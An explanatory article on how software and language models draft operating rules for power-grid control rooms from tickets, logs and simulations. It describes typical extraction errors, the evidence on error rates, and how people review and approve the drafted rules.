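# Human oversight and validation of AI-derived operating rules in critical-infrastructure control rooms

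## What operating rules are and why software now drafts them

An operating rule states what the people in a control room must do, or which limit they must keep, under given conditions. Electricity grids, railways, pipelines and nuclear plants all have such rules. Engineers have mostly written them by hand, from simulations and experience. Since the 1990s researchers have also built software that drafts them, at first by fitting simple formulas to simulated data and later by processing the texts that control rooms accumulate. A rule drafted by software can look like one an engineer wrote and still be wrong, so somebody has to decide how to check it and who may release it for use.

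### Operators, interfaces and N-1

An operator, called a dispatcher at many grid companies, runs a power grid from the control room. A laboratory manual for engineering students, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *电力系统动态模拟实验* (2021), divides the job into three parts. Operators monitor and control frequency, voltage, power flows, demand and generator output to keep them within prescribed values. They try to run the grid cheaply, with low losses. They also assess the grid's security and deal with faults, which develop so fast that a late or mistaken response can cause a large blackout.

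A rule for this work usually has a condition, then a limit or an action, and sometimes an exception. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid of eastern and southern Australia, publishes a running list of planned line outages, *High Impact Outages* (2026), whose entries show why the condition matters. The 16 February edition lists a 500 kV line in Victoria due out of service for seven hours two days later. AEMO treated the outage as high-impact only if forecast demand in Victoria exceeded 7,000 MW. Without that condition, the outage would have counted as high-impact on a mild day as well as a hot one. The 11 May edition lists an overnight outage of a 275 kV line in South Australia. One further failure during those hours could have cut the state off from the rest of the grid, so AEMO restricted the power flowing from Victoria while the line was out.

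This invented rule for a fictional grid has the same form: "With line A out of service, keep the flow across interface K at or below 1,200 MW."

An interface is a group of lines whose combined power flow operators keep under one limit. North American engineers often call it a flowgate. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, defines a flowgate as one or more monitored facilities, optionally paired with the facilities whose loss the engineer is considering, as reproduced in ps-wiki's *Flowgate* (2025). The optional facilities matter because the limit on an interface mostly guards against a loss that has not happened yet. NERC calls such a loss a contingency, which its *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) defines as the unexpected failure or outage of a component such as a generator, a line or a circuit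 breaker. The N-1 requirement is that the grid stay within its limits after the loss of any single element.

Suppose three identical parallel lines join two regions, and each can carry 1,000 MW. Together they could carry 3,000 MW, but if one tripped at that load, the other two would have to take 1,500 MW each and would overload. Under N-1, the limit for the group is therefore 2,000 MW. When a crew takes one line out for maintenance, either of the remaining two could still fail, so the limit "with one line out of service" is half that, 1,000 MW.

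In real grids, power divides unequally between lines, and another limit is often reached before the lines overheat. AEMO's *Victorian Transfer Limit Advice* (2025), a published set of limits for outage conditions, covers voltage stability (whether voltages hold up), transient stability (whether generators stay in step after a fault), voltage oscillation and voltage unbalance. An engineer has to simulate these because they can't be worked out from a line's rating.

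Some limits are more dangerous to break than others. NERC separately classifies those whose violation could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading outages. According to ps-wiki's *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*, operators may exceed one of these limits for at most 30 minutes, or less where the risk requires it. Setting a limit 200 MW too high is far more serious on an interface of this class than on a line that would only run warm.

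An operating rule, as the term is used here, may contain a limit, instructions for staying within it, or both. For example, a rule might set a limit of 1,200 MW and tell operators to reduce a certain generator's output when the flow gets near it. Software can get the limit right and the instruction wrong, or the other way around. NERC's standards also treat the two separately. *System Operating Limits* (2023), published by ReliabilityFirst, which oversees these standards in part of the United States, explains that one family of standards provides the method for establishing limits, while another covers how operators use operating plans to run the grid within them.

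### Writing rules by hand

To set a limit manually, an engineer usually picks a few typical conditions, such as a summer evening peak and a winter night, and models the grid on a computer in each. The engineer removes line A from the model and raises the flow across interface K step by step, testing at each step what would happen if any one other element were also lost. The limit is the highest flow at which the grid withstands every one of these losses, less a margin. The engineer records the limit with the condition it applies to, and operators keep to it until somebody repeats the study. Engineers call this offline work because it happens away from the live grid, often months ahead.

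Companies differ in how much their limits depend on live grid conditions. AEMO writes many of its limits as equations, which, according to its *Limits advice*, describe what the system can carry both in its normal state and under outages. An equation can include terms for demand or for which generators are running, so the limit changes with those conditions. In Shanghai, engineers from State Grid's East China branch and the Nari Group, a supplier of grid software, used a different approach. *Electronic Management Technology and Application of Structured Intelligent Stability Limit*, their 2022 paper, describes a structured library of interface rules inside the dispatch system, with software that identifies which rules apply and adjusts the limits accordingly.

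The best-known criticism of hand-written rules in this literature comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on the development status and application prospects of knowledge graph*, a review of one branch of artificial intelligence in electricity grids. They argue that experts take so long to derive rules by offline analysis and manual induction that they can cover only typical conditions and rarely revise the rules as the grid changes. Operators then fall back on conservative limits, which costs money. The rules can also be too optimistic, because the offline analysis left out a few extreme conditions and accidents.

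A fixed limit fitted to a few conditions will usually be too cautious in some situations and too optimistic in others. Suppose the 1,200 MW limit in the invented rule was right for the evening peak that the engineer studied. On a cool night the grid might safely carry 1,500 MW, so the rule would block 300 MW of cheaper power. On a day when a large generator near the interface has also failed, the safe limit might be 1,050 MW, and an operator following the rule could exceed it by up to 150 MW.

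Wang and colleagues do not show how common either error is. They give no count of rules left unrevised and no incident that followed from one, and they were making the case for a technology. The Economic Regulation Authority's *Limit Advice and Constraint Equation Effectiveness Review*, a draft report on Western Australia, found the network company's and AEMO's processes for producing limits there "relatively mature", and the reviewers found no non-standard or experimental methods. This is some evidence against the view that manual limit-setting is generally in disarray. It is weaker evidence against the narrower point about coarse limits, since a company can follow a mature process and still publish a limit that suits the grid poorly on a given day.

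The complaint has grown stronger since 2020 because wind and solar output changes hourly with the weather, so the handful of typical conditions represents less and less of the year. Tsinghua University, summarising a paper by its own researchers, cites the growing number of operating scenarios as a reason to simulate very many of them and let interpretable models learn security rules from the results. It adds that the power electronics connecting wind and solar plants to the grid complicate its stability. Lu, Wu and Liu (2025), in *Exploration of the Evolutionary Trends of Large Scientific Models for Power Systems*, also argue that volatile, nonlinear grids are hard to analyse with physical models. Lu and Liu work at Tsinghua and Wu at China Southern Power Grid, so the concern extends to at least one company that runs such a grid.

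### The automatic operator

The idea of having a computer find the rule predates the current interest in AI. The cover of a 1997 course text, Wehenkel's *Automatic Learning Applications to DSA* (dynamic security assessment, the study of whether a grid survives a disturbance), shows a table of simulated cases, each with a power level, the status of a line and an outcome, either stable or a voltage collapse. It also shows a rule learned from such cases: if the power is below 100 MW and the line is in service, the grid is stable. An engineer can read that rule, disagree with it and test it, which is harder with a large neural network. Wang and colleagues similarly observe that field staff find black-box models difficult to accept.

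Control-room software in Guangdong province, China, was first used for monitoring. *Design and Application of Electric Power Network Stability Real-Time Monitoring Software* (Lu, Chen and Ye, 2001) described a program that tracked the grid's actual connections, switched automatically to the interfaces that mattered in that configuration, and warned operators when one was heavily loaded. The next step was for software to produce the interface limits as well. Hongbin Sun of Tsinghua University and his co-authors published the principle and a prototype of this "automatic operator" in 2007. A paper on "fine" operating rules, meaning rules fitted closely to current conditions, followed in 2009.

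*Automatic learning of fine operating rules for online power system security control* (Sun, Zhao, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2016) is the fullest account in English. Their system takes the live grid state, identifies the critical interfaces, and uses simulations of conditions that may arise in the next period of operation to fit a short formula for each limit. With high-performance computing, it can update the rules every 15 minutes. Sun and colleagues tested it on an academic model grid and on the power system of one Chinese province, and judged the rules accurate and easy to interpret.

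The evidence for its use in daily operation is weaker. A Tsinghua University notice says that Sun's project lasted 17 years and that Guangdong and other provincial grids use the results widely, with "tremendous benefits" for security and economy. It also reports that experts at an appraisal meeting of the Chinese Society of Electrical Engineering praised the project as a breakthrough. But the notice comes from the developers' own department, and it lists Tsinghua's vice-president, a senior manager of the Guangdong grid company and Sun himself among those at the meeting. It does not give the number of interfaces covered, any measured saving or how often operators overrode a rule. The system probably went into service in Guangdong, but the claims about how well it performed there come from its developers.

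Software can now define the interfaces by several alternative methods. In *基于Q学习的电网运行断面动态生成方法*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), writing from Guangdong's dispatch centre, found so many of these methods that they trained another program to choose among them according to conditions. This raised accuracy on their sample by about 5.2 per cent, a modest gain which implies that no single method was best throughout.

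### Rules from text

Wang and colleagues use the name "automatic operator" for a program that would read text as well as simulate and fit. It would extract interfaces, limits and the factors behind them from dispatching rules and tickets, learn from text how operators handle faults, and store all of this in a knowledge base. An operator could then ask it a question and get a remedy or a warning. In 2020 this was largely a proposal, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that few people had built such a system for dispatching. Their most concrete example is Pach, a virtual assistant at the Hangzhou grid company, which had learned from safety regulations, work cases and professional papers, and had received more than 5,000 hours of speech training.

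Three kinds of record supply most of the raw text. An operating log is a running record of what control-room operators saw, what they did and when. A dispatch ticket is a written order or plan for switching, an outage or another operation, which the company keeps afterwards. A fault record describes what failed, how the failure showed itself and what fixed it. All three contain a great deal of working knowledge that never reached a manual, but they mostly describe particular occasions. A log entry might show that an operator held interface K at 1,150 MW one afternoon while line A was out, but not whether 1,150 MW was a limit, a precaution or simply that day's demand.

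Two technologies do most of the reading and storing. One is the knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in Wang and colleagues' example that an oil tank is part of a transformer. In a control room, the links might connect a line to the interface it belongs to, a type of fault to its remedy, or an outage to the limit that applies during it. Because each fact is a separate link, a program can follow the links from one to the next, and a person can inspect any one of them.

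A language model works differently. It is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It can summarise a ticket, answer a question or write a rule by repeating this prediction. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a tutorial for power engineers, that nothing in next-token prediction enforces the laws of physics or the limits of a power line. The model also has no inherent way to distinguish a number that a trusted program calculated from one that merely fits the sentence. It can write "at or below 1,200 MW" and "at or below 1,500 MW" equally fluently, and an operator cannot tell from the wording which is right.

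Using language models to draft rules is still attractive. Rojas and colleagues point out that an operator's work combines grid codes, outage reports and manuals with telemetry and simulation output, and a language model can process the text faster than any engineering department. If rules stay coarse and old because they take so much labour to produce, faster drafting addresses the cause. It also shifts labour from writing rules to checking them, because every draft needs review.

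### Wrong or stale, drafting or acting

A drafted rule can be wrong or stale, and the two faults look alike in the control room. A wrong rule was incorrect from the day the software produced it, for example because the model took 1,200 MW from a ticket about another interface or lost the words "with line A out of service". A stale rule was correct when made but no longer fits the grid, for example because the company has since built a line or closed a power station. Checking the source document exposes the misread ticket but not the stale rule, which still agrees with its source. Hand-written rules can have both faults too, and Wang and colleagues complain of each. The study left out an extreme condition, which makes a rule wrong for that condition from the start, and long years without revision make the rule stale.

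Drafting a rule is also different from acting on it. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on operations research and generative AI, describes how power systems are automating the second step. Operators once used optimisation programs for recommendations, which people then carried out. As renewables and fast-acting devices multiply, control becomes automatic, and specialists move to writing the rules and limits that the automatic controllers must satisfy. When software drafts rules for a control room, people act on them instead. A company could in principle automate both steps, with no person involved in either.

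Most current proposals keep people involved. *Framework and Key Technologies of Human-machine Hybrid-augmented Intelligence System* (Fan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), for example, sets out a design for large Chinese grids that combines human and machine intelligence in dispatching. In practice, approval separates drafting a rule from acting on it. A rule drafted by software is a candidate rule, and it should not affect power flows until an authorised person releases it for use in the control room, which makes it an approved rule. This is simple for a one-sentence rule about interface K, but a system that refreshes its rules every 15 minutes can produce 96 sets a day, and no control room has the staff to study each set the way an engineer studies a new limit. Either people must approve the method that generates the rules and leave individual rules to automatic checks, or the rules must change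 more slowly than the software allows.

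## How rules are extracted from logs, tickets and fault records, and where extraction fails

Software that drafts a candidate rule from text has to find the equipment, the limit and the conditions in sentences that people wrote in a hurry for colleagues who already knew the situation. Developers usually split the job into steps. The program cleans the text, recognises the names in it, links them to the company's model of the grid, works out how they relate, assembles an if-then rule and stores it with its source. A language model can do several of these steps at once, but errors can still occur at each step, and later steps rarely correct them.

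### One ticket, step by step

Consider an invented dispatch ticket from the fictional grid with interface K:

> A o/s Tue 0600–1800, insulators. K max 1200 until A back. Near limit, G2 down first. Not valid if B out, ring planning.

An operator on that grid would read it easily, but a program first has to clean it by expanding "o/s" to "out of service", splitting the sentences and supplying the unit missing after "1200". Real records are often rougher. Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, studied a month of records from a rice-processing plant before designing an extraction system for maintenance work orders. A typical entry was "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng" (somebody changed a bearing on the dryer elevator in the parboiling area). Chinese records have no spaces between words, so a program must also decide where each word ends. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Construction and Application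 of Power Grid Fault Handing Knowledge Graph*, worked on 1,035 fault-handling plans from one region of China and found that a general-purpose word splitter cut power-industry terms in the wrong places. Their program for sorting sentences by topic scored 0.86 out of 1 when it relied on the splitter and 0.97 when it read single characters.

Next the program marks which stretches of text are names, a step called named entity recognition. The usual method labels each character B where a name begins, I where it continues and O outside a name. Names in grid documents are hard to separate. One sentence in Guo and colleagues' plans is an instruction to the Shanxi provincial dispatch centre to keep the flow on the Zhiyan–Xin'an line within its limit. Its first six characters contain six overlapping candidate words, and the line's name consists of two place names.

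The software must then match each name to one object in the grid model, the database that gives every line, breaker and generator its own identifier. On the ticket, "B" might be line B or busbar B, and several power stations may have a "G2". Xu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *A construction method of dispatching operation knowledge graph of hydro power stations*, give three written forms for a single machine, roughly "unit #1", "generator #1" and "1# unit", which the software must merge. Guo and colleagues had more trouble with missing nouns. Writers listing two power stations put "power station" only after the second, so the program needed patterns to restore it after the first. Raj's system gives each match a confidence score of 0.98 where the record has a formal location code, 0.80 where it has only a recognised nickname and 0.45 where the spelling is only close.

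Finding the relations between the names is harder, because they often depend on small words such as "until" and "if". Developers can write grammatical patterns by hand, train a second model on labelled examples, or derive the relation from the types of the two things. Xu and colleagues derived relations from types. Their worked example is a regulation that requires hydropower staff to restore the station's own power supply quickly if it is abnormal after a generating unit starts to oscillate out of step with the grid. In their graph, the oscillation occurs on the unit, the oscillation leads to the abnormal supply, and the abnormal supply leads to the decision to restore it. The second link changes the meaning slightly. The regulation covers the case in which the supply happens to be abnormal, but the graph makes the oscillation the cause, because Xu and colleagues assign a causal relation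 whenever an event comes before a state.

From the ticket about interface K, a program should store these facts:

| Subject | Relation | Object | Words on the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage 1 | takes out of service | Line A | "A o/s" |
| Limit 1 | applies to | Interface K | "K max" |
| Limit 1 | has the value | 1,200 MW | "1200" (the program adds the unit) |
| Limit 1 | holds during | Outage 1 | "until A back" |
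| Limit 1 | does not hold during | Any outage of line B | "Not valid if B out" |
| Outage of A and B together | requires | Call to the planning engineers | "ring planning" |
| Flow near limit 1 | calls for | Less output from generator G2 | "G2 down first" |

The program can now assemble the rule. When line A is out of service and line B is in service, operators must keep the flow across interface K at or below 1,200 MW, and reduce generator G2 first when the flow nears that limit. If both lines are out, they must call the planning engineers. This rule adds a remedy and an exception to the earlier interface K rule.

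A rule in this form is a production rule, an if-then statement that a program can test against the current facts. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Knowledge Modeling and Implementation for Power Grid Dispatching and Control*, used production rules for a grid's stability regulations, which they thought had become too detailed for operators to memorise and reason about as text. They drew the regulations as a decision graph and then wrote them in Decision Model and Notation, a standard format for decisions that software can run. One Chinese provincial grid uses the resulting system in live operation. The format also helps with drafting, because a missing condition or unit leaves a visible empty slot but can go unnoticed in a fluent sentence.

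Assembling the rule also generalizes from the ticket, which covered one Tuesday, to every outage of line A in any season. A person or a program has to justify that generalization with evidence from outside the ticket.

The last step is to store the rule's provenance. Raj's system keeps a separate record for each fact, with a confidence score, the extraction method, the source field and the exact words. Every fact starts as "proposed" and becomes "verified" or "rejected" when a named person decides. People never edit the original rows. An engineer who doubts the 1,200 MW figure can look up the original text, "K max 1200", and see that the unit was a guess.

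A source reference helps only if somebody checks it. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), a study of literature reviews, planted errors in a table of extracted data and asked a language model to check the entries. When whole rows and columns were swapped, the model missed all 40 wrong cells and cited page numbers for them. A language model that drafts rules could similarly cite a specific but irrelevant ticket number for a wrong limit.

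### What trained taggers achieve

A trained tagger learns the B, I and O labels from hand-labelled sentences. The most directly relevant test is in *Research on Knowledge Graph Construction and Application for Online Emergency Load Transfer* (2025), by Lou, Liu and colleagues from China Southern Power Grid's control centre and Wuhan University. They used 3,676 fault-handling plans, 2,588 for total blackouts and 1,088 for N-1 faults. Each plan gives the fault's type, name and cause, and the steps for dealing with it. They drew 7,352 text entries from the plans, trained on four-fifths of them and tested on the rest.

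Lou and colleagues' tagger has three parts. ERNIE, a Chinese language model that Baidu trained on a large body of general text, converts each character into numbers that reflect its context. A bidirectional gated recurrent unit (BiGRU) then processes the sequence forwards and backwards. Finally, a conditional random field (CRF) selects the most plausible sequence of labels as a whole, so the tagger learns, for example, not to label a character as the continuation of a name when no name has started. They compared this tagger with a version that replaced the BiGRU with a similar component, a BiLSTM, and with a BiGRU alone.

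The evaluation measured precision, the share of items marked by the tagger that were correct, and recall, the share of items in the text that the tagger found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

| Tagger | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-BiGRU-CRF | 76.63% | 88.89% | 82.30% |
| ERNIE-BiLSTM-CRF | 39.23% | 92.59% | 55.11% |
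| BiGRU alone | 39.68% | 11.11% | 17.36% |

(Their discussion gives 11.11% as the F1 of the BiGRU, but according to their own results table that is its recall. People copy numbers into the wrong slot as well.)

Even the best tagger missed one real item in nine, and almost one in four of the items it marked was wrong. The BiLSTM version missed fewer, but three in five of its marked items were wrong. Lou and colleagues suggest overfitting, meaning the model learned its training examples too closely. The two designs are so alike that the gap may be due as much to how the weaker one was trained as to the component itself.

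The test may also have been easier than new plans would be, because many of Lou and colleagues' 3,676 fault plans probably repeat each other with small changes. A random split would then put near-copies of the training sentences into the test. Their graph covers all substations in a grid but has only 415 nodes and 822 links, whereas Guo and colleagues obtained 25,861 nodes and 54,824 links from fewer than a third as many plans. Part of this difference, however, comes from how finely each team divided the text.

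Other taggers have scored higher. Guo and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.953 for names and an average of about 0.90 for relations, using plans from a different region and different labels. Xu and colleagues reported 0.96 on hydropower regulations, up from 0.69 before they added word representations learned from general Chinese text. They trained on only 113 sentences, so that improvement is useful for a company with few documents. But they tested on only 14 sentences, so tagging a few more names correctly or incorrectly would have changed the score noticeably.

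None of these figures measures the share of rules that are correct. Lou and colleagues scored only the recognition of items. They extracted the relations with hand-written grammatical patterns, which they did not score. One of their example items is a passage of operating steps in which staff try to reclose a circuit breaker and, if that fails, close a different switch. The tagger earns full credit for marking where the passage begins and ends. The score does not measure whether the graph keeps the condition "if that fails", which is what matters to the operator.

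### Prompted language models

A prompted language model needs no labelled sentences. An engineer gives it instructions, a format and the ticket, and it writes out the facts or the finished rule. This saves months of labelling and lets the model handle phrasing that nobody anticipated. However, the model can invent a step that isn't on the ticket. A tagger can miss or mislabel a step, but it can't invent one because it only labels text already on the ticket.

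The evidence on how well prompted models extract rules is mixed, and little of it comes from control rooms. Raj compared a language model with hand-written extraction rules on 400 synthetic work orders, and the model was less accurate on every field. The hand-written rules identified the right component 96.2% of the time and the right kind of failure 88.9%. However, Raj wrote both these rules and the program that generated the work orders, which gives the rules an advantage they would not have in another plant. Raj also calls the numbers optimistic.

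Raj kept the model anyway, to extract facts alongside the hand-written rules. When the model and the rules disagree, the system keeps the rules' value, lowers its confidence by 0.15 and moves the fact up the queue for human review. The model may fill some empty fields at limited confidence, but never the component field. A control room could use the same system but bar the model from filling in equipment names and megawatt figures, where a confident guess does the most harm.

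The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model extracts rules. *Business as Rulesual* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models with five styles of prompt on 409 business and administrative documents, in which experts had marked 2,855 rules. Each condition in a rule had three parts: the thing being tested, a logical operator such as "equals" or "contains", and a value. The models did best on average when they first rewrote the text as a simple program with explicit branches and then extracted the rules from it. They did worst on average when the prompt included definitions of the logical operators, which were meant to stop them confusing one operator with another. For the ticket about interface K, the better prompt would have the model write out "if A is out and B is in" before drafting any sentence.

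Models have done far worse at extracting procedures from flowcharts. *Procedural Knowledge Extraction from Industrial Troubleshooting Guides Using Vision Language Models* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and Emmanouilidis, 2026) tested two models that read images on 12 Dutch troubleshooting guides from a manufacturer. Experts had marked 548 steps and decisions in the guides and 536 connections between them. The best F1 was 0.34 for the steps and 0.107 for the connections. With the standard prompt, one model found 27 of the 536 connections and added 324 false ones. The models were small (7 and 12 billion parameters) and the scoring was strict about wording, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do. It does show that recognising the boxes in a procedure is much easier than recovering the order and the branches.

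Newer models do better on a related task. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including several from 2026, on 300 questions about synthetic power-equipment records. One group of questions required the model to read a fault report, pick the parameters that fit the circumstances and apply a given rule to the measurements. The best model got 96.7% of these completely right, but applying an existing rule is easier than drafting one from a ticket. On questions that required comparing several devices, the best model got only 48.7% completely right, with a limit of 50 tool calls and 300 seconds per question. A rule about an interface also involves several lines at once, so the high score on single devices is weak evidence that a model could draft such a rule reliably.

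Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A knowledge graph and large language model based approach to security measure*, describe a system that combines the two technologies to fill in the safety measures on power work tickets. It finds similar past tickets through a knowledge graph, drafts measures from them by fixed rules, looks up the relevant safety specifications and gives all of this to a language model to complete. They report that it was more accurate than other models and that experts rated it higher. Retrieval gives the model real documents to work from, but if earlier crews regularly left out a measure, the first draft will omit it too, and the model can restore it only from the specifications.

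None of these tests used a current language model to extract operating limits from real control-room tickets. A company has no sound basis for estimating the error rate until it runs such a test on its own records.

### Six errors in a drafted rule

Most extraction failures fall into six types. The examples below show how each could appear in a rule drafted from the interface K ticket.

| Error | What the software might draft |
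|---|---|
| Wrong equipment | "With line A out, keep interface J at or below 1,200 MW." |
| Wrong number or unit | "With line A out, keep interface K at or below 1,200 amperes." |
| Lost negation | "The limit is valid if line B is out." |
| Lost condition | "Keep interface K at or below 1,200 MW." |
| Invented step | "Reduce G2, then switch in the capacitor bank." |
| Two rules merged | "With line A or line C out, keep K at or below 1,200 MW," when a second ticket set 900 MW for an outage of line C. |

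An extracted rule can also name the wrong equipment by covering too much of it. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), which deals with rules about who may open which files, treats this as a separate error type. For example, a sentence may grant access to a single item in a patient record, but the extracted rule covers the whole record. In a control room, the same error could turn a limit for interface K into a limit for every interface in the region.

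Number errors often start with a unit that everyone on the shift takes for granted. Guo and colleagues' plans record a loss of output as "232万", where 万 means ten thousand. The missing unit is presumably the kilowatt, which makes the loss 2,320 MW. A program that dropped the 万 and assumed megawatts would give 232 MW, a tenth of that figure. An operator would probably notice that error, but would not notice 1,250 in place of 1,200.

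An extracted rule that loses a negation means the opposite of the original, even though nearly every word is the same. One remark in Raj's records mixes Hindi and English: "grease nahi tha, brg jam" (there was no grease and the bearing jammed). A program that missed the "nahi" would record that grease was present. Language models can make the same mistake in plain English. *RuleWeaver* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules, includes a case where a model found the relevant facts but applied an exception the wrong way round.

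Lost conditions are perhaps the most dangerous failure, because what remains is a complete sentence. The short-text field in Raj's work orders holds 40 characters. It would cut "Hold K below 1200 MW while line A is out and B is in" after "out", losing the most important condition. Operators may then keep to 1,200 MW on a day when both lines are out and the safe limit is far lower. If "while line A is out" were lost instead, the limit would apply all year and waste money.

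Conditions can also form a chain. Xu and colleagues' hydropower regulations call for an emergency stop when a unit is running above 115% of its rated speed, the vanes that control the water have failed to close, and the speed is still rising. If the software misses the vane condition, it will recommend a stop even when the vanes have closed. If it misses the stop itself, the operator gets a list of symptoms and no instruction.

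Models have invented steps even when the prompt forbade it. On some guides, one model tested by Gil de Avalle and colleagues repeated nearly the same entry under new numbers, and on one guide it produced 132 false entries and 15 correct ones. A longer prompt that explained the diagrams and told the models not to invent anything lowered that model's precision on steps from 0.305 to 0.203. But *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference* (2026), which extracted procedures from industrial videos, reported no invented entities across its runs. Invention depends on the model and the task, so a company can't assume that either result will hold for its own tickets.

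Whether a model has wrongly merged two rules depends partly on what counts as one rule. More than 30% of the rules in Yang and colleagues' documents depended on another rule's outcome or ran in parallel with another rule, so a model has many chances to join branches that should stay separate. *Tacit Knowledge Extraction* points out that there is no single correct way to divide a procedure into steps, so precision and recall cannot fully measure how well a model does it. One engineer might reasonably write the interface K ticket as one rule and another as three, but neither would accept a version that applied the limit for line A to the outage of line C.

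Small error rates in individual fields add up quickly across a rule. If a rule has five fields (the interface, the line that is out, the limit with its unit, the exception and the remedy), and the software gets each right 95% of the time with independent errors, the whole rule will be right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Out of 200 drafted rules, about 45 would contain at least one error. At 99% accuracy per field, about 95% of rules would be fully correct, but about ten of the 200 would still contain an error.

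Real errors are not independent. An illegible ticket may spoil all five fields at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer rules. If all the errors fell on the same rules, 95% of the rules would be fully correct, compared with 75% if no two errors fell on the same rule. So 77% is close to the worst case for fields of this accuracy, but it is still possible when a developer advertises 95% accuracy per field. Wang and colleagues measured a gap between field accuracy and whole-answer accuracy in PowerBench. On the questions about several devices, their best model got 74.0% of the individual fields right but only 48.7% of the whole answers. Another model got 30.4% of the fields and 2.7% of the answers. Developers should report the share of whole rules that are right, because that number is more useful to a control room.

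### When the extraction is right and the rule is wrong

Even software that reproduces every ticket exactly can draft a bad rule, because what operators did is only indirect evidence of what was safe.

The evidence is weakest for N-1 limits, because the further loss they guard against hardly ever happens while line A is out. Suppose operators held the flow at 1,200 MW on 40 days without trouble, and the chance of losing a further line on any one day was 1 in 2,000. The chance of seeing no such loss in 40 days is about 98%. The log would look the same if the true limit were 1,000 MW, so the 40 days are very weak evidence for the 1,200 MW rule.

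Rare emergencies are missing for the same reason. Fault-handling plans fill some of the gap, since engineers write them for faults that have not occurred. But the plans that Lou and colleagues used covered only N-1 faults and total blackouts, and many difficult situations lie between the two, such as the loss of two lines during a storm. Xu and colleagues likewise note that hydropower regulations are concise and don't list every situation and its remedy. Software trained on such documents may lack relevant guidance when an operator most needs help, and a language model may generate an answer even without that guidance.

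Temporary workarounds can also produce incorrect rules. If a protection relay near interface K is faulty for three months and operators hold the flow at 1,000 MW until someone replaces it, the log will contain dozens of consistent entries at 1,000 MW. A program that counts repetition as evidence will rank that figure above the correct one. Raj's system ranks the likely causes of a failure by adding up the past events that point to each, with extra weight for facts that a person has verified. That is sensible when each event is a new observation of a machine, but forty entries in an operating log may all come from one decision on the first morning, copied from shift to shift.

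The categories in a record can also mislead. Raj found some bearing and belt replacements recorded as preventive maintenance and comparable work recorded as corrective. Raj also found three repair orders for one elevator within a month, with nothing linking them. A program that relied on the labels would rate the plant's maintenance schedule as good and miss the failing elevator. These records come from a rice plant, so they don't show how often control-room logs have the same faults. But operators also fill in forms under time pressure, and there is no obvious reason to expect their records to be more accurate.

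Most of these problems would be manageable if people wrote down their reasons. Raj's work orders listed the cost and the parts but mostly omitted the symptom, the cause and the action taken. When the same failure has occurred at least twice on a machine and fewer than half of the cases have a well-supported cause, Raj's system sends a question to the technician who has worked on that machine most often. It stores the answer as a proposal until somebody verifies it. A control room could likewise ask the operators who wrote the tickets for interface K why they chose 1,200 MW. One might answer that it came from a stability study, another that it was the figure on the previous ticket. An engineer could check only the first answer, and would have to go back to the simulations behind the limit to do so, because the text contains no more evidence for the number.

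## How limits are learned from simulations and measurements

An engineer can use tickets to identify which lines a rule concerns, but rarely to determine how much power those lines can carry, because the limit depends on conditions that change by the hour and that ticket writers seldom record. Suppose one ticket gives interface K a limit of 1,200 MW with line A out, and a ticket from another day gives 1,110 MW for the same outage. Both limits could be correct if a nearby power station was producing more on the first day, but software comparing the tickets would report a contradiction. An engineer can check whether both are correct only by simulating both days.

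### From the live grid to a formula

The automatic operator that Sun and colleagues built starts from the live grid state and determines which interfaces are critical in it.

Next it calculates an initial transfer capability for each interface, meaning the most power that can cross it safely. A power flow calculation gives the voltage at every point and the flow on every line for one pattern of generation and demand. A continuation power flow automates the step-by-step test that engineers run by hand. It raises the transfer by adding generation on the sending side and demand on the receiving side. For example, with line A out, the grid might survive every further loss at 1,230 MW across interface K, but at 1,240 MW the loss of line C would pull voltages too low. The transfer capability would then be 1,230 MW. Ordinary power flow calculations tend to fail numerically as a grid approaches voltage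 collapse, and the continuation method is designed to keep solving up to that point. *Analytic Deep Learning-based Surrogate Model for Operational Planning with Dynamic TTC Constraints* (2020) uses repeated power flows instead, because they combine well with simulations of the moments after a fault.

That result holds for one grid state. To find how the limit changes as the grid does, Sun and colleagues' program runs Monte Carlo simulations. It generates many random variations on the changes expected in the next short period, such as a rise in demand or a drop in one plant's output, and finds the limit for each.

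The program then selects the few quantities that best predict the limit. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) gives an example from a slightly different task, predicting whether a grid would survive a fault on one particular line. Wind production near the line alone predicted this correctly 88.0% of the time, and adding total demand raised the figure only to 90.0%. The flow on a neighbouring line did nearly as well as the wind, at 86.5%, so the program's first choice was one of several near-equivalents. A selected quantity may therefore only be correlated with the real cause, and a rule built on it can fail when that correlation changes.

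Finally, the program fits a straight-line formula by least squares, choosing the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Suppose the quantity that matters most for interface K is G, the output in megawatts of plant P, whose generators help to hold up voltages nearby. Five invented cases, standing in for the thousands of a real study, give this formula for when line A is out:

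limit = 900 + 0.6G

| G (MW) | Simulated limit (MW) | Limit from the formula (MW) | Error of the formula (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,095 | 1,080 | −15 |
| 400 | 1,100 | 1,140 | +40 |
| 500 | 1,230 | 1,200 | −30 |
| 600 | 1,260 | 1,260 | 0 |
| 700 | 1,315 | 1,320 | +5 |

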